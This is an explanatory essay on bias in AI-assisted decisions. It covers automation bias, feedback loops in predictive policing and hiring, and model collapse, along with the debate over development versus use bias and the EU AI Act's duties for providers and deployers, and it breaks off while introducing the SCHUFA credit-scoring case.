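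After the AI was turned off, the error rates were 15% for people who had read the warning, 24% for those who had not, and 6% for people who had never used the AI. Only the difference between 24% and 6% was clear. The experiment therefore confirms that the errors persist, but how much the warning reduced them is somewhat uncertain.

Participants in all these experiments did an easy, artificial task, and the researchers tested them minutes after the AI's help ended. There is less evidence from real work. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues of clinicians who repeatedly saw a model's predictions. The clinicians' own decisions changed, apparently because they had intuitively worked out what the model relied on. If their later decisions enter patients' records, a new model could learn from them.

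### Patrols that follow the record

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed a feedback loop that can occur without anyone's judgement changing. Predictive policing programs use records of past crime to decide where to send patrols, and patrols can only discover crime in the places they visit.

Their model has two districts, A and B, and one officer. Each day the program sends the officer to one district, with a probability equal to that district's share of all recorded crimes. Any crime the officer finds goes into the record. Suppose crime is equally common in both districts, and the officer finds some on half of the days spent in each.

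1. The record starts with six crimes in A and four in B, perhaps by chance or because of earlier policing.
2. The program therefore sends the officer to A with a probability of 60%.
3. The chance of a new record that day is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% for A and 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% for B.
4. After 100 days, the record has on average 36 crimes in A and 24 in B, so A's share is still 60%.

The program never detects that the districts are alike. The record also looks more convincing because it now holds 60 crimes instead of ten, but the extra 50 reflect where the officer went.

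The 60% is an average over many possible histories. In any one history, early chance events move A's share up or down before it settles. Ensign and colleagues show that the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers. If the record starts with six crimes in A and four in the other district, A ends up with more than half of the patrols about three times in four. If it starts with one crime in each district, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

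A small real difference in crime makes the result more extreme. If a patrol finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the program eventually sends every patrol to B, although B should get only about 52%. B's share of the new records is always slightly higher than its share of the old ones, so its lead keeps growing.

Real programs also use crimes that residents report, which do not depend on where officers go. These reports reduce the problem but do not remove it. Ensign and colleagues used estimates of drug crime in two areas of Oakland, California, one of which should have received 56.7% of the patrols. When the model used only crimes that officers discovered, it sent all the patrols to that area. Their formula gives the area about 60% of patrols if reported and discovered crimes count equally and residents report accurately.

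The proposed correction discards some records of discovered crimes, with a larger share discarded from the district that gets more patrols. The program keeps each record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. In the example, it keeps 40% of new records from A and 60% of those from B. The chance of adding a record on a given day is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12% for A and 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12% for B. Because the two districts add new records equally often, A's share drifts towards 50%. Giving records less weight the more often their district is patrolled would have the same effect without discarding data.

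When the researchers applied this filter to the data going into PredPol, a commercial program, its simulated predictions varied around the right values without any change to the program itself.

The correction assumes that officers are equally likely to notice and record the same conduct in both districts. Suppose crime is equally common in both, but officers record it on 60% of visits to A and 40% of visits to B. The corrected program would then settle on 60% for A, because it adjusts for how often officers visit but not for differences in how often they record crime on those visits. In Suresh and Guttag's terms, it fixes a sampling problem but not a measurement problem. The model is also much simpler than any city, and these results come from mathematics and simulation, not observations of real patrols.

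### Applicants whose results nobody sees

Hiring has a similar gap, because a company learns how well the people it hired do the job but never how well the people it rejected would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Ensign and colleagues mention the same difficulty with tools that predict reoffending, because whether someone reoffends can be observed only after they leave prison.

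Suppose 60% of applicants with ordinary qualifications would do well in a job, in both group A and group B. Because of flawed early data, a hiring tool estimates their chance of doing well as 60% in A and 40% in B, and the company hires only applicants with a predicted chance of at least 50%. It hires people from A, and about 60% do well, as predicted. It hires nobody from B, so it gets no results that could show the 40% estimate is wrong, and the tool would appear accurate if tested on the company's own employees.

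If the tool had put B's chance at 80% instead, the company would have hired people from B, seen 60% of them do well and corrected the figure. Overestimates therefore tend to disappear as results come in, while underestimates can last indefinitely.

The tool's later predictions depend on how the developers treat the missing results. If they leave rejected applicants out of the data, B's predicted chance stays at 40%. If they count every rejection as a failure, which is roughly what happens when a tool learns to predict past hiring decisions, it falls further. If the company hires 20 people from B regardless of their scores, about 12 will do well, showing the error. When the tool's low scores are right, such trials lead the company to hire more people who do badly, so it might limit them to applicants just below the cut-off.

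A recruiter who makes exceptions also produces some results, but they can be misleading. Suppose she hires only those B applicants who impress her on the phone, and 80% of them do well. A model trained on their application forms and results, but not the phone calls, will estimate that 80% of B applicants succeed, and will overrate later B applicants. In the notation used earlier, she selected people on z, and the model has only x.

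### Models that learn from generated text and images

People publish much of AI systems' output online, and developers collect training data from the same websites. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate of 15 billion AI-generated images in circulation online. A later model can therefore learn directly from an earlier one's output, even if no one's judgement has changed.

When models are trained on text that earlier models generated, rare material is lost first. Suppose that 1% of the cover letters a model writes describe a career change, the same share as in its training data. If developers train the next model on 200 of these letters, there is a 13% chance that none of them mentions a career change (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Later models trained only on generated letters cannot recover what is missing. Real training sets are far larger, but some of their material is also far rarer than 1%, so it can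 be lost in the same way.

Variety shrinks for a related reason. If each model fits a bell curve to n values drawn from the previous model's curve, using the variance of that sample, the expected variance falls by a factor of 1 − 1/n each round. With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 rounds is about 37% of the original. Researchers call this gradual loss of variety "model collapse".

A model's output can also differ from the proportions in its training data. AlDahoul and colleagues compared 88,714 faces from Stable Diffusion's training data with 10,000 images that SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, generated from the prompt "a person". Men and women were equally common in the training sample, but 65% of the generated people were men. The share of white people fell from 63% in the training sample to 47% in the generated images. The comparison is rough, because the sample was only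 part of the training data and included images whose captions did not use the word "person".

Fresh photographs in the training data would limit how far such a shift could go. Suppose the share of men in each model's images is 15 percentage points higher than in its training data, and the first model learns only from photographs, half of which show men. Its images are then 65% men. If each later model learns from equal amounts of original photographs and the previous model's images, the share rises to 72.5% and then approaches 80%. If only a tenth of the data is generated, the share levels off at about 67%. If all of it is generated, the share keeps rising until every image shows a man.

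Generated data can also reduce a bias if people control what goes into it. AlDahoul and colleagues used the image generator SDXL to make images of people in 21 professions for each of 12 combinations of race and gender, then trained a separate version of SDXL on the images for each combination. Their system picks one of the 12 versions at random for each request. It produced men and women about equally often and the six racial groups in nearly equal numbers, even for professions that were not in the training images.

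To increase variety within a group, however, the researchers used real photographs. SDXL gave almost all Middle Eastern men beards, and its images of Middle Eastern people had an average similarity of 0.61, where 1 means identical. This fell to 0.41 after further training on photographs from Flickr. Sorting a model's own images can correct how often each group appears, but it is unlikely to supply kinds of faces that the model rarely generates.

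### When a loop reduces bias

A feedback loop can also reduce a bias. In an earlier example, an even-handed recruiter who followed a model's advice 80% of the time (a reliance of 0.8) reduced its 20-point disparity to 16 points in the final decisions. If a new model learns from those decisions and reproduces their disparity exactly, its disparity is 16 points. With the same reliance, the next model's disparity is 12.8 points.

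This works only if she stays even-handed. In the longer dot experiment, people took on about a fifth of the program's bias. If the recruiter moves a fifth of the way towards the model's disparity in each round, their disparities meet at 10 points and stay there. If training exaggerates the disparity by half, the bias grows even if her judgements never change.

| Model's disparity | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
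|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter stays even-handed | 20 | 16 | 12.8 | 10.2 | 0 |
| Recruiter learns from the model | 20 | 16 | 13.6 | 12.2 | 10 |
| Training exaggerates by half | 20 | 24 | 28.8 | 34.6 | Keeps growing |

The numbers are invented, and real disparities have an upper limit, but they show that the same reliance can accompany a bias that fades, settles or grows. In the simple case without learning, the bias fades if reliance multiplied by the exaggeration factor is less than 1. Glickman and Sharot's network exaggerated its training bias about fivefold, so reliance would have to be below about a fifth for the bias to fade.

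Retraining a model on a recruiter's decisions can also make it more biased. If the recruiter favours men by 10 points and the first model is perfectly fair, retraining raises the model's disparity towards 10 points. This kind of feedback loop moves the model towards the judgement of whoever contributes independent decisions, so it improves the model only if that person is fairer than the model.

Information from outside the loop is a more reliable correction. In the policing model with equal crime rates, accurate reports from residents bring the patrols back to an even split, even if the program gives those reports little weight. If residents of one district report a larger share of the crimes that occur there, the split reflects that difference in reporting instead. For a hiring tool, the equivalent might be a work test that assessors mark without seeing the tool's score, or labels from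 people who have never used the tool.

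## Whether the distinction is analytical or categorical

A recruiter's over-reliance on AI this year can become a flaw in next year's training data, which raises the question of whether development bias and use bias are two different kinds of bias. According to the categorical thesis, every instance of bias in a decision made with AI is one or the other, never both, and which one it is depends on the nature of the bias, regardless of the purposes of the person classifying it. According to the analytical thesis, the distinction separates aspects or causes of a case so that people can explain or repair it, and one case can involve both kinds of bias.

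One real case of bias that belonged to both classes, or to neither, would refute the categorical thesis. The analytical thesis is harder to refute because it allows for cases with only one cause. It would fail only if separating the two didn't help anyone explain or fix anything.

Arguments about this distinction often treat three questions as one: whether the two concepts differ, whether every instance falls under only one of them, and whether anyone can separate the causes in a given case. The answers can differ. For example, length and width are different concepts, but every rectangular field has both, and nobody can work out how many of its square metres come from its length.

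### Five reasons for a categorical line

A defender of the categorical thesis could argue like this:

1. Development bias belongs to an artefact, and use bias belongs to a mind.
2. They violate different norms. A model's output should be fair and accurate, while a person's reliance on it should be justified.
3. Each can exist without the other.
4. Different tests detect them.
5. Different remedies correct them.
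6. So they are two kinds of thing, and every instance of bias belongs to one of them.

Some people reject even the claim that an artefact can be biased. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, call this the neutrality thesis. On this view an algorithm is like a hammer: people can use it in biased ways, but it is not itself biased. Fazelpour and Danks reply that developers optimise a model for some measure of success and so build in a judgement about what matters. Suppose a university trains a model to predict "student success" and measures success by first-year grades. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, the model may count against them in a way that a model of second-year grades would not.

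A harder objection is that the same bias can occur in both an artefact and a mind. Johnson imagines Mary, who is rejected by three graduate programmes in mathematics. One evaluator openly believes that women are worse at abstract thinking. Another sincerely believes in equality but finds Mary somehow less suitable. The third is a computer program trained on the careers of past students. All three go from the fact that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable. Johnson identifies the bias with that pattern of inference, whatever carries it out, and warns that treating human and computer bias as fundamentally distinct makes it harder to apply lessons about one to the other.

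The defender can answer that how a bias works still matters, and Johnson agrees. In another of Johnson's examples, the assumption that men are dangerous can operate in a person's perception or reasoning. Seeing many counterexamples may correct the perception, while argument may correct the reasoning. But both occur in one person's mind, so if such differences were enough to create separate kinds of bias, there would be many more than two.

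Dividing the sources of bias into minds and artefacts also misplaces some of them. Annotators' prejudices are in their minds but enter a system during development. The language model that accepted false assurances about computer code was over-relying on advice, even though it is an artefact.

### Whether models and users answer to different norms

The claim about norms has the best philosophical support. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that moral norms apply to predictive models themselves, separately from the norms for decisions people make with them. On their principle, a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. Suppose a model predicts correctly for 90% of people in an advantaged group and 70% in a disadvantaged one, and a redesign would change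 these figures to 89% and 80%. The existing model would presumably be unjust, even before anyone acted on its predictions.

They keep the norms apart partly because combining them leads to a circular argument. An official can't justify a decision by pointing to the prediction behind it if the official first has to judge that prediction by the decisions it will lead to. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, also separates the two, and proposes replacing the search for one criterion of algorithmic fairness with two smaller problems, one about predictions and one about allocating goods.

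However, the distinction between predictions and decisions does not exactly match the distinction between development and use. If developers program a tool to reject everyone who scores below 60, they have made an allocation decision before any recruiter uses it.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, regard fairness as a property of social and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and call it a "category error" to apply the word to a tool apart from its social context. For example, the makers of a risk assessment tool might guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some figure if courts use certain cut-offs for low, medium and high risk. If a judge follows the tool only some of the time, the real disparity may be larger. If she is also more willing to depart from it in some kinds of case than in others, the guarantee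 may be worthless.

This example shows that a court can be unfair even when it uses a fair tool, but it doesn't rule out unfair tools. It also relies on distinguishing the tool's disparity from the judge's departures from its advice, since otherwise nobody could explain why a fair tool didn't produce a fair court.

A different problem is that the norm for users refers to the model. A recruiter who gives a precise score and an imprecise one the same weight may be over-relying on only the imprecise one. A defender of the distinction can reply that two things can be distinct even if a judgement about one depends on the other. Whether a driver is going too fast depends on how icy the road is, but the speed and the ice are still different things. This reply seems right, and it is enough to show that the concepts differ. But nobody can diagnose over-reliance by looking at the user alone, because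 the diagnosis also depends on the model.

### Biases that occur apart, together or in neither place

Development bias and use bias can occur separately. Fazelpour and Danks note that an unjust decision can result from a biased algorithm advising an unbiased person, an unbiased algorithm advising a biased person, or bias in both. But a patient can have both measles and flu, even though each can occur alone. A defender of the categorical distinction will say that this patient has two illnesses, each of exactly one kind.

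That reply doesn't help when neither the model nor the user is at fault, such as when a recruiter naturally reads a correct rank of 80 as a probability.

Some cases also move from one category to another when only the developers' intentions change. Danks and London imagine someone in the United Kingdom, where people drive on the left, using a self-driving car that its developers intended for the United States. They attribute the resulting bias to using the car outside its intended context, and concede that this is arguably the user's bias rather than the algorithm's. If the developers had intended the car for the whole world, the same failure, in the same car on the same roads, would arguably come from its training data.

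The defender could answer that what a thing is sometimes depends on its history. A forged banknote may match a real one in every physical detail and still be a forgery. But developers' intentions are often vaguer than a banknote's origin. If a company sells a tool "for hiring" without considering which countries its customers are in, there may be no fact about whether a customer abroad is using it outside its intended context.

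### Different tests and different remedies

Researchers can test a model on matched résumés without a recruiter, and they can test recruiters without a model by giving them advice the researchers wrote. But some biases appear only when researchers test the two together. The benefits official who acted on the model's flags more readily for one group created a disparity that neither he nor the model showed alone. A defender of the categorical view can still attribute that disparity to how he used the flags, probably correctly. But a test measures the effect of whatever researchers vary, so having two tests shows only that they can vary the model and the person separately. They could also vary the time limit or the colour of the score, and nobody would conclude that each has its own kind of bias.

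The argument from remedies has a similar weakness. Danks and London admit that sources of bias "sometimes blur together", but they keep their classification because the right response depends on the source. Sometimes developers can adjust the algorithm, and sometimes the person using its results has to change. This is a good reason to ask where a bias came from, but not to think there are exactly two kinds. Collecting more records and replacing biased labels are also different remedies, and both address development bias.

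A change on one side can also correct an error on the other, as when developers stop ticking by default a "reject" box that recruiters too often leave ticked. Who can make a change depends on how companies divide the work. The defender can say that this ability is what separates the two sides, since developers can retrain a model and an employer usually can't. But an employer that built its own tool could make changes on both sides, and the biases would be no different in nature.

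### What counts as one instance

The arguments so far show that the concepts differ. Whether every instance falls under just one of them depends partly on what "instance" means.

If each biased decision counts as one instance of bias, the categorical thesis is false. In the hiring example, correcting either the model's score or the recruiter's over-reliance on it would have got applicant B an interview, so both the model and the recruiter's reliance on it caused the decision.

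If an instance of bias is a single fault in a single component, the thesis is more plausible, because most faults lie either in the model or in how someone uses it. But it is then nearly true by definition. Because anyone can split a mixed case until each piece has one label, the result is not evidence that bias comes in two natural kinds.

Even then, a single act can have both labels, as when an annotator accepts one model's wrong suggestion and so passes it on to the next model. The defender could say that each fault has only one label relative to a given system. That rule is sensible, but it makes the labels like "buyer" and "seller", which describe a person's role in a particular sale rather than a kind of person.

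Stinson finds it hard to decide which of Friedman and Nissenbaum's three types of bias Street Bump shows. Street Bump was a phone app that detected bumps during car journeys and reported them to a central system for allocating road repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so the app failed to make the allocation fairer. The choice to collect data through phones came during development, but the records became skewed only as people used the app, and none of those people misread anything or relied on it too much.

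### Dividing one gap between two causes

The remaining question is whether anyone can separate the causes in a particular case. Suppose a model has a disparity of 0.20 (20 percentage points), and a recruiter with no disparity of her own follows it with a probability of 0.8. By the earlier formula, the gap in invitations is 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16. The gap falls to zero if the developers remove the model's disparity, and also if the recruiter stops following the model.

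One way to measure a cause's contribution is by how much of the gap would disappear without it. By this measure, the model and the recruiter's reliance on it each account for the full 0.16, so their contributions add up to twice the actual gap.

Another way is to add the causes one at a time, starting from a fair model that the recruiter ignores. If the model's disparity comes first, it has no effect until she relies on the model, so this order attributes the whole gap to her reliance. The reverse order attributes the whole gap to the model. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages over the two orders and assigns 0.08 to each cause.

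The shares in an equal split depend on how finely we list the causes. Suppose the recruiter follows the model because she is short of time and the screen displays a "high confidence" badge, and she would ignore the model if either condition were missing. There are now three necessary causes, and the Shapley value assigns about 0.053 to each. The model's share has fallen from a half to a third, although the model, the recruiter's behaviour and the gap have not changed.

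So far, removing the recruiter's reliance has meant that she ignores the model completely, but only her excess reliance is a bias. The split therefore also depends on how much she should rely on the model's advice, and the table compares three answers to that question.

| Deserved reliance | Gap if she relies on it correctly | Model's Shapley share | Excess reliance's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
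| 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

In the middle row, the model's disparity adds 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 if it comes first and 0.16 if it comes last, for an average of 0.13. In the bottom row, the recruiter has made no mistake, so all of the gap is development bias, even though the gap would still disappear if she ignored the tool.

### Bricks and mortar

Geneticists have had a similar argument about nature and nurture. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), Lewontin distinguishes choosing between alternative causes from dividing up causes that work together. A doctor may reasonably ask whether a patient's disorder comes from one rare gene or from many common genes interacting with the environment. But it makes no sense to ask whether a person's height comes from genes or from environment, because everyone's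 height comes from both.

Lewontin uses the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't determine who contributed more by comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick. The model's disparity and the recruiter's reliance are like mortar and bricks, because the formula multiplies them and neither produces a gap alone. The different ways of counting therefore disagree, and there is no natural way to divide the gap between the two.

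We can divide the blame in some mixed cases but not in others. We can do so when each source adds a separate amount to the gap. Suppose the recruiter has a disparity of 0.10 when she decides alone, the model has one of 0.20 in the same direction, and she follows it half the time. The gap is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. Removing her disparity would reduce the gap by 0.05, and removing the model's would reduce it by 0.10, which together account for the whole gap. As long as her reliance stays the same and the advice doesn't change how she judges on her own, we can reasonably attribute a third of the gap to her prejudice and two-thirds to the model.

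Scientists often try to avoid the problem by looking at variation across many cases. They ask how much of the difference in height between people goes with differences in their genes, rather than how much of one person's height comes from genes. Lewontin objects that the answer describes only the population studied and can change completely in another.

The same thing would happen with hiring tools. Suppose a researcher studies three companies whose even-handed recruiters all have a reliance of 0.8, and whose models have disparities of 0, 0.10 and 0.20. The gaps are 0, 0.08 and 0.16, and all the variation comes from the models. Another researcher studies three companies with the same model, whose disparity is 0.20, and reliance of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The gaps are 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, and all the variation comes from reliance. A company with a disparity of 0.20 and a reliance of 0.8 could appear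 in both studies, and its managers would conclude that bias is a problem of models or of people depending on which study they read.

Removing one source of variation can even increase the total variation. If recruiters' reliance ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 and models' disparities range from 0 to 0.20, the gaps range from 0 to 0.12. If every company then trains its recruiters to follow the model 80% of the time, reliance no longer varies, but the gaps range from 0 to 0.16.

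*Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) reports wide agreement among later philosophers that crediting either genes or environment for one individual's trait makes no sense. It accepts that one factor may be responsible for more of the variation in a population, but argues that the usual statistical technique measures this badly.

### Comparing remedies without dividing the blame

One objection is that employers need to know what would happen if they changed something, not what share of the bias each cause accounts for. They can compare the effects of two changes even when the causes interact.

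Lewontin's paper recommends studying what geneticists call the norm of reaction, a table of the result for every combination of genes and environment. For an even-handed recruiter, the equivalent table would show the gap for every combination of model and level of reliance on it.

| Model's disparity | Gap at reliance 0.8 | Gap at reliance 0.5 | Gap at reliance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
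| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

For a company in the top left cell, halving the model's disparity reduces the gap by 0.08, while lowering reliance to 0.5 reduces it by 0.06. Lowering reliance further, to 0.2, would reduce the gap by 0.12 in total. If the company has already lowered reliance to 0.5, halving the disparity reduces the gap by only 0.05.

The objection is therefore correct, but it supports comparing particular changes from a particular starting point, not assigning each source a natural share of the gap. The employer also has to consider each change's other effects, since recruiters who mostly ignore an accurate tool may miss good applicants. The employer can do all this without deciding whether the gap is "really" development bias or use bias.

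### Whether it helps to test a model on its own

The analytical thesis still depends on the separation being useful, and some authors doubt that it is. Selbst and colleagues argue that researchers who examine only a model, its inputs and its outputs fall into a "framing trap", and that they should also analyse the people and institutions around the model. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* similarly calls for an "interactionist perspective", though an interaction requires at least two things that researchers can tell apart.

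Narayanan (2025) goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, arguing that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. If this were true everywhere, measuring development bias separately would be of little use, but the evidence is mixed. In Kentucky, judges overrode a tool's recommendations in ways that increased racial disparities, so the tool's properties were a poor guide to the result. In the University of Washington experiment, by contrast, participants' choices closely followed the AI's recommendations.

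Narayanan also points out that companies advertise hiring tools that have passed bias audits, while he knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of whether its tool predicts job performance. One of his examples is Retorio, which scores applicants' videos. It gave the same video a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the applicant's face. The testers found this serious fault by examining the tool without any recruiter, so the example is also evidence that such tests can be useful.

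The two sides are closer in practice than their language suggests. Selbst and colleagues concede that including everything around a tool would make analysis impossible. They recommend drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social one, and being clear about which parts an evaluation covers. An auditor could do this by measuring a model's disparity, estimating how judges respond to its scores, and reporting both along with the result.

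Stinson treats where a bias arises and who is to blame for it as separate questions, because a dataset can be biased even if the people who collected it acted responsibly, and programmers with good intentions can build a biased model. The same distinction applies to use. A recruiter who over-relies on a score has made the error, but her employer may have given her thirty seconds per applicant, and the developers may have told her the score was highly accurate.

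## How the law assigns responsibility for each kind of bias

There is no natural way to divide the blame for an unfair decision among the developers, the employer and the recruiter. Lawmakers can instead give each party its own duties and penalise whoever neglects them. The European Union's AI Act does this by setting separate duties for those who make AI systems and those who use them. Two court cases, one European and one American, concern whether the company that produced a score can escape responsibility because somebody else made the final decision.

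### Duties under the AI Act

Under the Act, the provider is the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The deployer is the party that uses the system under its own authority. In the hiring example, the company that sells the scoring tool is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Most duties concerning bias apply only to high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring, education and credit scoring.

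The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law of 8 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed many of its rules. The table shows how the amended Act applies to a hiring tool.

| Provision | Who it concerns | Subject | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Provider | Examining data for bias and reducing it | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 4a | Provider or deployer | Permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias | 2 August 2026 |
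| Article 14(4)(b) | Provider | Enabling overseers to stay aware of automation bias | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15(4) | Provider | Limiting feedback loops in systems that keep learning | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Assigning competent people to oversee the system | 2 December 2027 |

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 but were delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. Even then, a tool already on the EU market can generally stay on sale without meeting them until its design changes significantly. For now, an employer or applicant who complains about a biased hiring tool must rely mostly on other laws.

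Article 10 covers several of the sources of development bias that Suresh and Guttag identified. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, providers must examine their data for biases likely to endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures against any they find. The data must be sufficiently representative and suit the place and setting the system is intended for. Providers must also address labelling and their assumptions about what the data measure. A rule like this would have required the makers of the American health algorithm to consider whether cost was a good measure of need.

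Checking for bias often requires sensitive data. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault in that algorithm only because they knew which patients were Black. EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects, but not sex or age. The original AI Act relaxed this restriction only for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and to deployers, because biases "could also result from the actions of the deployers", according to the law's preamble. An employer could presumably use such data to check whether its recruiters override a tool more often for one ethnic group.

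Under Article 4a, an organisation may use these data only if it can't check for bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It may not share the data with anyone outside the organisation, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias. Article 4a doesn't require deployers to look for bias, so an employer that suspects its recruiters of selective adherence may investigate but doesn't have to.

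Two provisions deal with feedback loops. Article 10 directs providers to look for bias especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Article 15(4) requires providers to develop systems that continue to learn after release in a way that eliminates, or reduces as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. If a hiring tool learns from the applicants whom recruiters rejected on its advice, one or both provisions will apply, depending on whether it learns continuously or the provider trains a new version. Feedback would be harder to catch when it passes through people's memories, because former users of a biased tool may repeat its errors when they label new data, even though the labels contain no machine output.

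Article 14, on human oversight, is the main provision on use bias. Providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. They must also enable overseers to interpret the output correctly and to override it. A provider would probably fail the interpretation requirement if its screen showed a rank of 80 that recruiters naturally read as a probability.

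When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Separate checks might work better than the two-person crews in Skitka and colleagues' study, unless both people simply defer to the system's match.

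The deployer's main duty here, under Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 4, on AI literacy, also applies to deployers, but the Omnibus weakened it. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to support their staff's learning, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

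A company's role can change. An employer that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to score job applicants can become the provider of a new high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider must then cooperate, for instance by sharing what it knows about the chatbot's limitations, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

### The awareness duty and its critics

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division of duties does not match the causes of automation bias. The provider has the explicit duty to enable awareness of the bias, but the bias occurs among the deployer's staff, who oversee the system. The provider controls some of the causes, such as the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls others, such as workload, training and the choice of overseer. For example, a provider can warn about over-reliance,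 but it can't stop an employer from overloading its recruiters.

They see a considerable risk that providers will read the duty as requiring only a notice in the manual. They think a notice would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so awareness measures have to work. Experiments support this concern, since warning people about automation bias prevented only some of the errors it causes.

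Laux and Ruschemeier also think that deployers probably have an awareness duty already. Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias, but it requires "necessary" training and support, and they argue that courts should read that word together with Article 14, which names automation bias. Training that ignores the bias would then hardly be adequate. They call this interpretation plausible rather than certain.

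They also criticize the Act for naming only one cognitive bias, automation bias. As far as they know, no earlier EU law had named any. The phrase appeared in the European Commission's draft of April 2021, and the legislative history gives little reason for singling it out. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion or confirmation bias, although either could lead an overseer to reject good advice. A provider worried about Article 14 might therefore design a system that encourages people to doubt it. The employer would lose the benefit of good advice that its overseers rejected, and some applicants would lose interviews that the tool had correctly recommended.

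Automation bias can also undermine the Act's test for which systems are high-risk. A provider may conclude that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk because it plays only a minor part in a decision, for example by checking an assessment a person has already completed. If the person then changes a sound assessment to match the system's output, the system's part is no longer minor, but the awareness duty does not apply because it covers only high-risk systems. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to consider automation bias before claiming this exception. The exception is not available for tools that profile individuals, so the gap matters less for applicant scores than for some other systems.

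Enforcement might be the hardest part. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision, such as a recruiter's acceptance of one wrong score, is rarely enough to prove automation bias. Re-running the decisions as an experiment would usually cost too much, so they expect courts to depend on expert witnesses. An expert could examine what the overseers learned about automation bias, or use time stamps to check whether they spent enough time on each case.

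Even experts may not know what the right decision was. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a provider treats a hiring tool as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the employer may reasonably judge the selection fair. A court would instead apply discrimination law, which in Europe has relied less on fixed statistical thresholds. If the provider, the employer and the court can each use a different standard, it is hard to prove that an overseer who accepted the result was biased towards the machine.

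Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, covering all relevant cognitive biases and ideally binding deployers as well as providers. The standards could include a checklist of known causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but doubt that lawmakers would require anything so expensive. They chose standards because they thought an amendment to the Act was unlikely in the near future. The EU amended the Act a year later but left Articles 14 and 26(2) unchanged, and the standards are late, so the proposal could still be adopted.

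There is a reasonable case for the Act's approach, and Laux and Ruschemeier make part of it themselves. EU product safety law has traditionally concentrated on whoever puts a product on the market. A provider that stops preselecting "reject" fixes the problem for every customer at once. Research on automation bias is also unsettled, and a detailed list of compulsory measures could be wrong for many workplaces. The focus on over-reliance may reflect a choice to keep power with people, even if they sometimes wrongly overrule a good system.

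These arguments support giving providers a duty, but they don't justify leaving the deployer's duty vague. Employers control some of the most important causes of bias. Human reviewers often fail to correct biased advice, so a rule that depends on them should specify the conditions they need. A short list of requirements, such as a minimum time per case and a record of how often reviewers overrule the system, would still allow for differences between workplaces.

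Under the Act as it stands, a provider that failed to examine its data cannot excuse itself by blaming careless recruiters, because Article 10 applies however customers use the tool. The provider has a better argument if its data and design were sound and the employer overworked its staff. An employer who blames the tool still has to show that the people overseeing it had enough training, authority and support. Both the provider and the employer may have failed in their duties, and one's failure does not excuse the other's.

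### When a score is itself a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled on the case of a German woman, OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase the data she believed was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough account of how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions.

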